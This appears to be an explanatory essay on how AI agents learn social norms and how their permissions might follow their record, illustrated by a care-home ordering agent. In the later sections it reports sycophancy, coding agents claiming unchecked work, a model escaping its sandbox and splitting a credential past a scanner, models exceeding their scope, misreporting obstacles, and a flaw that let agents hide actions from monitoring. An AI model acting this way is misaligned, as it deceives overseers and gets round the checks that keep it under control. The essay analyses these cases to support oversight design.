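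The elements are more useful to the manager when considered separately. Young children can spot many norm violations but struggle to fit norms into their own plans, and the same could be true of a program. Malle and Scheutz expect that people might trust a robot as a monitor if it detects violations well, but would require more before letting it make decisions. The home could likewise have the agent flag suspicious requests long before letting it answer them. In *Learning How to Behave*, which presents a later version of the framework, Malle and Scheutz call norms and vocabulary the constituents of moral competence, and judgement, action and communication its activities.

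### Learning from cases

Kuipers has sketched how a machine might acquire these abilities. Some moral decisions leave no time to think, the situations are too varied for simple rules, and the machine therefore has to learn from experience. He proposes that it store its experience as cases with four parts:

⟨situation, action, resulting situation, evaluation⟩

Suppose the ordering agent has these two cases in its memory:

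| Situation | Action | Result | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual pharmacy asks for a birth date | Send it | Tablets arrive that evening | Good |
| A new pharmacy asks for a diagnosis | Refer the request to a nurse | Tablets arrive a day late | Good |

A pharmacy that a resident has never used asks for her date of birth before shipping an antibiotic. The agent would handle this case at several speeds.

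1. **Matching, in seconds.** The agent looks for the most similar stored case. It picks the first, because both pharmacies asked for a birth date, and sends the date.
2. **Review, that night.** It compares the result with what it wanted. The antibiotic came on time and nobody seems to have suffered, so it stores the new case as good.
3. **Explanation, the next morning.** A nurse asks why this pharmacy has the resident's birth date. The agent answers that it treated the request like one from the usual pharmacy. She replies that the resident hadn't approved this one. The agent changes the evaluation to bad, and starts to record whether a resident has approved each pharmacy.
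4. **Abstraction, over months.** After several dozen cases, the good disclosures to pharmacies all have the resident's approval and the bad ones don't. The agent forms a rule that it must not send personal details to a pharmacy that the resident hasn't approved.

The rule can then match new requests as quickly as the original cases did, but it needs the right level of generality. If the agent had concluded that it must tell nothing to anyone the resident hasn't approved, it would refuse to talk to an ambulance crew. Kuipers observes that a more abstract case matches more situations but is worse at separating good actions from bad ones.

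Each part of this design draws on a theory of ethics. The cases come from virtue ethics, in which people learn by practice and example, and the rules come from deontology, the ethics of duty. Kuipers bases the review of outcomes on utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce and is usually too slow for urgent decisions. This review is weak for norms like privacy, because a breach often leaves no trace in the outcome. In the example, the agent's review found nothing wrong, and the mistake came to light only when the nurse asked a question. A machine that can't explain itself truthfully will keep storing its errors on such norms as successes.

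Scheutz and Thomas Arnold want a robot's decisions to follow explicit rules that people can trace. Kuipers replies that they underestimate how complicated real situations are. He may be right, but the manager could read a page of rules in minutes and never get through ten thousand cases. Kuipers's design is also only a sketch. He leaves open whether a machine can compute the evaluations, how it would learn a new moral concept such as self-defence, and when one robot's expertise can safely be copied into another.

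### A newcomer among strangers

Language models have read about most common norms, so asking them whether it is rude to jump a queue reveals little about whether they can learn new ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms hidden in a simulated world. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a café, shop or similar place, where it has errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The hidden norm might forbid one of the doors, require people to walk round the room in one direction, or make the queue zigzag. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red cross that everyone can see then appears on the offender.

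The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and it records its current belief about the norm at each step. The researchers then freeze its final belief and give it two new errands, designed so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes both errands without violating the norm.

| Newcomer | Success without any violation | Share of errands finished |
|---|---|---|
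| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 100% |

These results are for the room where the newcomer learned, and Opus 5 did almost as well in an unfamiliar one (51.3%). The smaller open models mostly scored zero. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and the human score counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm, so the gap between people and Opus 5 is probably smaller than 33 points. Li and colleagues included the human score mainly to show that the tasks were possible.

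The way the models learned is more worrying than their scores. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less when they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all when they watched others behave properly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed norm without punishment, and gave up the belief only when it was punished itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

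A new nurse who hears a colleague told off for discussing a diagnosis in the corridor learns not to do the same. An agent that learns mainly from its own punishments would have to wrong a resident before it learned each norm. Newcomers in NormGym can't ask about the norms, but GPT-5.6 Sol's success more than doubled when it was told the norm. An agent in a care home can ask, so a designer would probably gain more by making it ask than by waiting for it to become more observant.

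Training has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. This raised its success from 0% to 13.7%, but its beliefs still hardly responded to what others did. Real communities would be harder in some ways. NormGym's norms never change, and its punishments are immediate and unmistakable, whereas a resident who dislikes what the agent told her daughter may say nothing for a week.

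### Norms and other people's habits

A newcomer that watches others still has to separate what the group requires from what some members merely happen to do. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in a group of language models that discussed difficult exam questions. A small model joined two others, which shared their reasoning only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise, they answered "No response."

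Newcomers could not learn the norm just by remembering the last ten discussions, even with a much stronger model. They did considerably better with a separate component to infer the norm or to rewrite their messages to resemble the group's, but the results varied a lot with the model and the type of norm.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case or scattering exclamation marks. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying leaves them worse off, but the models kept copying, ran short of words, and did worse on both the norm and the exam. The strongest component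 lost more than half its performance on each.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a better result. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues used a strong model and norms it had already mastered, and a red cross is a much clearer signal than silence. Gillian Hadfield worked on both studies, so neither is an independent check on the other.

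An agent can harmlessly copy a habit like using exclamation marks, but copying other habits can do harm. Suppose a friendly nurse adds each resident's diagnosis to the delivery notes because she thinks it helps the driver. Nobody has told her to stop, since nobody else reads the notes. An agent that copied her would repeat her mistake on every order.

### Following norms that change

People don't always leave others to guess their norms. A resident may say "Don't share my medical records", and a month later, "You may tell my husband what I'm taking." Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built a program called SocialBot to handle such changes. It treats sharing as forbidden unless the person concerned has allowed it, and settles conflicts between her statements as follows:

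- A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier ban. The husband may hear about the prescriptions but not the rest of the records.
- A later ban that covers everything in an earlier permission cancels it.
- A narrow ban survives a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban wins where they do.

Before SocialBot answers a question about someone, it tries to prove from her statements that she would permit the answer. If it fails, it says that it can't tell. Olson and colleagues tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues, and it answered all of them correctly. They compare this result with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. The dialogues were built from the same kinds of conflict that the program's rules were written to settle, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules match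 what people mean.

Suppose a resident quarrels with her daughter and tells the agent not to discuss her prescriptions with the daughter. After they make up, the resident says, "You can share my records with my family." The agent still follows the narrower ban, so the daughter gets no answer. This is a safe mistake, but a nurse would ask the resident whether she meant to include her daughter.

SocialBot has other limits, most of which Olson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it only on sharing people's tastes in things like food and drink. It considers one person's norms at a time, so it couldn't weigh a resident's wishes against her doctor's. It also treats duties as permissions. If the resident says "You must tell my children if I fall ill", the program will tell them if they ask, but it won't contact them on its own.

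### Learning a norm and helping to change one

None of these systems takes part in changing a norm. NormGym's norms are fixed and have no purpose, so a newcomer has nothing to gain by objecting to one. SocialBot follows a change that somebody else has already made.

Suppose the home's rule about approval keeps delaying antibiotics because some residents are too confused at night to approve a pharmacy. To help change the rule, the agent would have to notice the pattern, tell the staff and propose something better, such as letting residents choose a second pharmacy in advance. It would need to give a reason the staff could check, perhaps a list of the delays, and answer objections. Until the staff decided, it would have to keep following the old rule or refer urgent cases to a nurse. If it began using second pharmacies without asking, it would be breaking the norm rather than helping to change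 it.

People may not welcome such proposals. Malle and Scheutz expect people to give robots a low status, and those with low status can't always criticise freely. A robot would therefore need to know when to keep quiet and when safety overrides politeness. In some teams, it might have to earn trust before anyone let it enforce norms. An agent's freedom to criticise may thus grow with its record, like its freedom to place orders, but it should not have to earn the right to report danger.

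### When the group is wrong

Suppose the night staff dislike paperwork, and stop answering the agent's messages for an hour whenever it reports a missed dose to the manager. Wynn and colleagues' experiment used almost the same punishment. The better the agent was at learning norms, the sooner it would discover what the night staff wanted and stop reporting missed doses.

A newcomer that learns arbitrary norms perfectly will learn harmful ones just as well, and neither benchmark would detect this. They miss it because they test with arbitrary norms, which researchers need to exclude what a model has already read. Wynn and colleagues warn that better norm learning could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier. Normative competence is therefore only weak evidence of trustworthiness until someone also checks which norms the agent refuses to learn.

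### Telling people what they want to hear

An agent can also fail through sycophancy, a language model's tendency to adopt or flatter the views of whoever it is talking to. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used stories from an online forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and compared models' independent judgements of those users with their replies to them. Models that had judged a user to be in the wrong often didn't tell the user so. They also softened their reactions to unpopular opinions. For example, a Llama model partially agreed with users in 46.8% of the cases where it had independently disagreed, and fully agreed in 39.5% of the cases where it had independently agreed only in part.

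The independent judgements weren't necessarily right, since models often disagree with one another about morality. But the gap suggests that the failure lies more in moral communication, the last of Malle and Scheutz's elements, than in moral cognition. A test that asks only for verdicts can easily miss such a failure. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises such tests for focusing on verdicts instead of reasoning, and for using ready-made scenarios that point out the morally important features. The care-home manager could make the same comparison by showing the agent an anonymous account of a nurse's decision, asking for its opinion, and later checking what it told the nurse.

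Flattery may also make people behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI for eight rounds. The sycophantic AI made them less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on it. But the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic version to regard the user as being in the wrong, whatever the story, so the study compared flattery with polite disapproval. An adviser that judged each case fairly might have had a different effect from either.

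An agent must sometimes give way, because one that never changed its mind couldn't learn a norm from anyone's objection. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studied how eight models revised their answers to moral dilemmas, where several answers are defensible, and concluded that sycophancy is the visible part of a broader process by which models update their beliefs. If so, training a model to resist users could also make it worse at learning from them.

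The difference between learning and giving in depends on the evidence. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues that describes sycophancy as irrational updating in response to a user's bias. Suppose the agent's records put the chance that a resident has approved a pharmacy at 20%, and a nurse says that she has. Suppose also that nurses say this 95% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it isn't. The agent should then revise its estimate to:

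(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.70

So the agent should take the nurse seriously, though 70% is still too low to justify sending a birth date. If she repeats the claim more sharply without having checked anything, she adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 70%. An agent that raised its estimate to 99% because she sounded annoyed would be sycophantic, even if she turned out to be right. If she said she had just spoken to the resident, a much higher estimate would be reasonable.

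### Limits that the group can't change

The limits that staff can't lift by agreement could include a duty to report every missed dose to the manager. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* supports such limits by distinguishing a particular society's norms from "morality", meaning objective norms that may contradict them and might not exist in anybody's mind or behaviour. An agent built on this distinction would store what the night staff expect separately from what it should do, so it could accurately predict that a report would annoy them and still send it.

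But whoever sets the limits can be wrong, and Kuipers points out that rules always have exceptions and unintended consequences. Fixed limits are best for a few serious wrongs that people can describe in advance. They wouldn't have caught the friendly nurse's delivery notes, because nobody had anticipated them.

### Teaching an agent reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, has an agent learn reasons instead of only which actions people like. Her simulated robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People may stand on the bridge, where the robot could knock them into the river, or fall in and drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot learns rules that connect facts to duties:

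- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

Each rule holds by default, and an order of priority settles conflicts between them. The robot starts without the rules. When it drives past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. The same kind of feedback teaches it which rule takes priority.

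Kuipers's agent needed dozens of cases to form its rule about pharmacies. With Dargasz's method, it could have formed the rule as soon as the nurse said that the resident hadn't approved the pharmacy. The method also gives some protection against sycophancy, because annoyance isn't a reason and wouldn't fit the form of a rule. The manager could also read the rules, and if she found "if the night shift is busy, don't report missed doses", she could delete it and ask who had taught it to the agent.

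An agent trained with Dargasz's method learns whatever reasons the judge gives it, and it adopts bad reasons as quickly as good ones. Dargasz suggests that the judge could be a group of people with a stake in the system, but the method wouldn't help if that group were the night staff. In her tests, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so it never contradicted itself or got tired. She writes that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another is "arguably" reasoning soundly. Many people would call that a terrible decision, and the robot's logic can't settle the disagreement because its priorities came from the judge.

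### Richer models of value

An agent needs a way to represent what people care about before it can learn from them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways lose too much information. A ranking of preferences records what someone chose but not why, so a compulsion looks the same as a considered value. Plain text can include reasons, but an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what counts as helpful in a new case. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, for example, being helpful could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

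One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which specify what can count as a value or a norm without dictating which ones people should hold. In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they pay attention to when making it. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

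Suppose a nurse tells the ordering agent to stop bothering her at night. A ranking of preferences would record that she likes fewer messages, and a written instruction might say "do not disturb staff after ten". If the agent asked what she was trying to protect, she might say she wants to give her full attention to the resident she is with. The agent could then hold its paracetamol questions until morning and still interrupt her about a missed dose, because that also concerns a resident who needs her attention.

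Edelman and colleagues also discuss how to recognise a norm, citing work in which agents look for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This test might correctly exclude the night shift's silence, since each nurse's dislike of paperwork explains it. But it might also wrongly exclude the norm of reporting missed doses, if nurses report them partly to keep their jobs. It works better to ask whether everyone affected could accept a practice, since the residents would certainly object to hidden mistakes. However, the agent then has to imagine the objections of people it may never have consulted.

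Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. A process that people consider fair can produce a bad result. A language model that interviews people may flatter them or suggest answers that they then accept as their own. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

For now, the manager could get some of the benefit by limiting what each person can teach the agent. Any nurse could teach it when to send routine questions, but only a resident could let it tell her family more, and the night staff couldn't change what it reports about missed doses. Sycophancy would then do less damage, because the agent couldn't disclose a diagnosis just because the nurse on duty told it to.

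## How can permissions follow an agent's record?

Even if the ordering agent learns the home's norms well, the manager still has to decide what it may do without asking. She could use graduated autonomy, in which an agent's permissions widen or narrow with its record. If she instead fixed the permissions on the day she installed it, a year of good or bad work would not change them. Whoever designs a graduated system has to decide what each permission covers, how much evidence is needed to widen permissions, and who or what can take one away.

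### A level for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a job by observing one professional and has a separate level for each skill.

| Level | What the agent may do | Stock orders in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people, and produce nothing | It reads the nurses' past orders |
| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts, all of which a person reviews | It drafts practice orders |
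| L1, draft | Produce work that a person approves before it has outside effects | A nurse approves each order before it goes to the supplier |
| L2, autonomous | Act alone under monitoring, while a person handles exceptions | It sends the orders itself |

The move to L0 requires only a person's authorization after a period of observation. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's work on a skill into windows of equal size. For each window, it calculates the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. A promotion then has these conditions:

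1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of outputs reach a minimum score.
4. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose the home uses windows of 50 orders, a limit of 2% and no scorer. Nurses correct 4 of the agent's first 50 orders, then 3, 2 and 1 in the next three windows. The latest correction rate is 2%, which is within the limit and below the first window's 8%. The manager signs, and the agent may then send stock orders without a nurse's approval. Substituting for blood thinners stays at L1 because it is a different skill.

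Under the starting assumption behind the beta formula, one correction in 50 leaves only about a 27% chance that the agent gets at least 98 orders in 100 right, so the manager would do well to choose longer windows. As written, the first condition also prevents the promotion of an agent that never needs correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero, while an agent that starts badly meets the condition easily. Weber and Taneja presumably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by requiring only that the rate has not risen.

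A low correction rate may also mean that the nurses have stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this, and recommend monitoring how carefully people review and occasionally planting an error for them to find.

The system lowers a skill's level without a person's approval when the correction rate passes a second limit, or when the agent is too uncertain because its work no longer resembles what it has done before. Suppose that limit is 10%, and a supplier starts packing gloves in boxes of 200 instead of 100. The agent keeps ordering the same number of boxes. Nurses correct 6 of the next 50 orders, or 12%, and the system returns stock orders to L1. To get back to L2, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, and the manager has to sign again.

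The nurses noticed this mistake because the storeroom filled up with gloves. At L2 nobody approves orders in advance, so a less visible mistake would count as a success, and the correction rate could fall after a promotion even if the agent's work stayed the same. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) has a better arrangement for this stage. It adds a level between human approval of every action and full freedom, at which the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample. The manager could then estimate the error rate from the sample instead of waiting for mistakes to become obvious.

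Corrections can increase even when the agent hasn't got worse. When the staff adopted their norm about approving pharmacies, corrections to the agent's disclosures would have jumped even though its behavior hadn't changed. Weber and Taneja distinguish this kind of change in people's methods from a decline in the agent's performance. The agent has to learn the new methods, whereas a decline calls for more frequent review.

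They have not tested the ladder, and no agent in their pilot gained or lost a level. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers for qualities such as practical usefulness. No person checked the scores. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the first model had material on a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics, and returned to 0.957 when the system changed how it produced answers.

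### One score for the whole agent

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, give the whole agent one level, from 0 to 5. At regular intervals, their policy takes estimates of the agent's trust, its stability and the risk of its situation, each between 0 and 1, and combines them into a readiness score. With the baseline weights:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

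If the ordering agent has trust of 0.8, stability of 0.9 and risk of 0.3, its score is 0.5(0.8) + 0.3(0.9) − 0.2(0.3) = 0.61.

| Readiness score | Matching level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 to just under 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.35 to just under 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.50 to just under 0.65 | 3 |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.80 or more | 5 |

The agent therefore starts at level 3. From then on, the policy makes it harder to rise than to fall:

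- The agent rises one level after three readings in a row that are at least 0.05 above the top of its current band.
- If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent falls at once to the level that matches the new score.
- In all other cases, it stays where it is.

To move from level 3 to level 4, the ordering agent needs three consecutive scores of 0.70 or more. Trust of 0.9, stability of 0.95 and risk of 0.1 would give a score of 0.715, which is high enough. If the manager then discovered the agent's false reports and its trust fell to 0.4, the score would drop to 0.465 and the agent would go straight to level 2.

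If the score instead falls more slowly, by 0.09 at each reading, it drops from 0.61 to 0.16 after five readings. A score of 0.16 matches level 0, but the agent is still at level 3 because no single drop has exceeded 0.10.

Shihab and colleagues measured this weakness in a simulation. They generated 100 sequences of 100 readings, in which conditions worsened from reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. They compared their policy with a symmetric one, which needs three readings in a row to lower a level as well as to raise it. The table shows the average number of bad readings, out of 20, at which the level was higher than the score justified.

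| How conditions worsened | Fast-demotion policy | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| Over 10 readings | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.89 | 9.85 |

The policy works very well when an agent breaks suddenly, but it does worse than the simpler alternative when an agent deteriorates gradually, as an ordering agent would if its product list slowly went out of date. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to a low score as well as a sudden drop, but they haven't tested it.

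The weights also create two problems. Risk can subtract at most 0.2, so an agent with perfect trust and stability still scores 0.6 in the most dangerous situation, which is enough for level 3. The maximum score is 0.8, so no agent can reach level 5, which requires 0.85. Shihab and colleagues say they chose the weights and band edges without fitting them to data. All the readings were synthetic, no agent took part, and the levels granted no actual permissions. The simulation therefore shows how the rule behaves, but not whether it would protect a resident.

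### Skills or whole agents?

Separate permission levels for each skill suit an agent that is better at some skills than others. In Larsen and Moghaddam's example, a sales agent may assess potential customers freely but only draft contract negotiations for a person to handle. A single level would either restrict its customer assessments or let it negotiate contracts on its own.

Dishonesty in one skill can extend to others. If the agent falsely reports that a resident has approved a pharmacy, a skill-by-skill system might lower only the agent's level for disclosures, even though it may also be misreporting substitutions. A single score would restrict everything, including paracetamol orders that a pharmacist has checked and found correct. The manager could keep separate levels but add a rule that a proven false report lowers the level of every skill whose record depends on the agent's reports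 about its own work.

Agents' records often seem to include claims of completed work that nothing has checked. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, and in 57.8% of them nothing had checked the work between the edit and the claim. The other 42.2% may include failures, since the researchers counted any check that ran, whether or not the code passed. They propose that checks should support at least 95% of an agent's completion claims before several agents may build on one another's work. The data come from actual use, but by only one person, and the proposed threshold remains untested.

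Nearly all these designs raise permissions slowly and lower them fast, because keeping a good agent under supervision wastes some of a nurse's time, while leaving a bad one unsupervised could injure someone. But suddenly demoting an agent or canceling its access is safe only if somebody can take over the work at any hour.

The evidence used for promotion also shapes what an agent learns to be good at. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks, whose promotion depends on sustained success rates and how quickly they resolve problems. In a care home, rewarding speed would favour an agent that didn't wait for residents' consent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets stricter rules for evidence. It counts a change as a promotion if it allows even one consequential request that the old limits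 blocked, and it rejects evidence that has expired or doesn't fit the agent's new powers. Two hundred good orders under £500 would therefore not qualify an agent to spend £5,000.

Some actions should need approval however good the agent's record is. Larsen and Moghaddam list legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions. In the home, the list might include any dose above the maximum and any disclosure about a resident who is hiding from someone. Such cases are rare, so even a long record contains little evidence about them, and nobody can take back an address once the wrong person has it. Larsen and Moghaddam also stop the language model from editing its own level. Only a person can raise it, and ordinary code outside the model checks it before each action. They propose the scheme in a position paper and have not tested it or worked out how good results should lead to a promotion.

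Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an agent's ability should set only an upper limit on its freedom. They describe two systems in use at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this by itself, but a person approves its consequential actions because a careless repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but only gives advice, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is underground. These deployments show that a company can work this way. They don't show whether the chosen levels prevented any accidents, and Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework to future work.

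### What developers say and do

Companies that build language models also expand and restrict what their models may do, usually by judgement rather than formula. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, the company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust in it grows. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and compares Claude to experienced senior professionals whom people trust to work without a checklist.

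Anthropic says it makes that comparison partly because Claude is highly capable. But others have also had years to watch a senior professional work, and Zheng and colleagues argue that capability alone doesn't justify permission. However, giving Claude discretion in how it thinks about a problem is different from giving it access to the supplier's account, and a care home that used Claude would still decide which orders it could send. The constitution also keeps some hard constraints that apply however good Claude's judgement is. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

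OpenAI has taken a real model through something like a demotion and a promotion. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions said. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split it in two and reassembled it later.

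OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under monitoring, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

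The model had no chance to earn this access by good conduct in the meantime. OpenAI restored it because both the model and its supervision had changed. That is a reasonable ground, since the old record described a system that no longer existed. But OpenAI also wrote the tests and graded the failures. One failure it rated "low-severity" was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

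A good result doesn't carry over to the next version either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its scope 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in late September OpenAI withheld the update, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the update fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to users. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and give up less easily, so part of the problem came from an intended improvement.

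A permission that depends on monitoring is only as safe as the monitoring. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Later that month, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

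On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI evaluated its behaviour, isolated research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that can halt the model's tasks. But according to its safety card, the model more often leaves out obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether GPT-6.2 reports better than GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI accepted more risk.

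### Trustworthiness or appetite for risk?

Critics could make the same complaint about any system of graded permissions. An agent's level may reflect how much risk an organisation will accept rather than how trustworthy the agent is. Zheng and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they tie an agent's allowed level to "the level of accountability that an organization is willing to assume".

A simple calculation supports the complaint. Let *p* be the probability that an order is right, *c* the cost of checking it and *H* the cost of a bad order. If a check catches every mistake, it is worth skipping only when (1 − *p*) × *H* is less than *c*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*H*. With checks at £2 and bad orders at £100, the agent needs to be right more than 98% of the time. In a more cautious home that puts the cost of a bad order at £1,000, it needs to be right more than 99.8% of the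 time. If an agent is right 99% of the time, the first home's manager would be justified in letting it work alone, and the second's in supervising it.

So a level on its own is a poor measure of trustworthiness. Changes in level can still be informative if the threshold stays fixed, because then only new evidence about the agent can change the level. The manager should set the thresholds before she looks at the record, and log any later change to them separately from the agent's promotions. If she lowers a threshold during a staff shortage and the agent is promoted as a result, anyone reading the log can see that the promotion came from the home's lower standard rather than from new evidence about the agent.

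She can also adapt Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust by secretly running a weakened version of the agent on practice orders and seeing whether its level falls. If the level stays the same, it isn't measuring trustworthiness. Shihab and colleagues' policy would pass this test if the agent became worse suddenly, but would usually fail if the decline were gradual. Weber and Taneja's policy would pass only if the nurses noticed the mistakes.

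Whose tolerance for risk should set the threshold is still an open question. The manager saves the nurses' time when she stops having them check disclosures, but the residents bear most of the harm if a disclosure goes wrong. A resident hiding from her husband has good reason to want a stricter threshold than a busy manager does, and she should be able to require a nurse's approval for every disclosure about her, however good the agent's record becomes.

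## When does a good record mislead?

Suppose the ordering agent has now placed 1,000 orders, and a pharmacist has checked every one and found no mistakes. Because of this record, its maker installs it in 500 care homes, which each place 100 orders a day. The managers want to know how many bad orders to expect among the 50,000 placed each day.

### Harm too rare to have happened yet

If the agent gets each order wrong with probability *p*, and the orders are independent of one another, the chance of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

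(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no mistakes occur in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the mistake rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. After 1,000 orders without a mistake, the upper limit is 0.3%, so the record can't rule out 150 bad orders a day for an agent that handles 50,000.

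The true failure rate could be far lower than this limit. An agent that failed 0.3% of the time would have only a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The beta formula estimates the rate at 1 in 1,002, or about 50 bad orders a day. Adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, instead of one of each, lowers the estimate to about 25.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, and they recommend using whatever one already knows. They also warn that using a cautious upper limit in a later decision can lead to a worse choice. Suppose nurses make 100 mistakes in 50,000 orders, and the upper limit for the agent is 150. A manager who treats that limit as her estimate would keep the nurses, even though the agent probably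 makes fewer mistakes than they do. If fatal errors worry her, she should count each one as a greater harm rather than raise its probability.

A clean record also depends on how hard people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before accepting a report of no harm. If the pharmacist notices only half of the bad orders, the upper limit doubles to 0.6%, or 300 a day. For leaked birth dates, which nobody may ever notice, the limit could be much higher.

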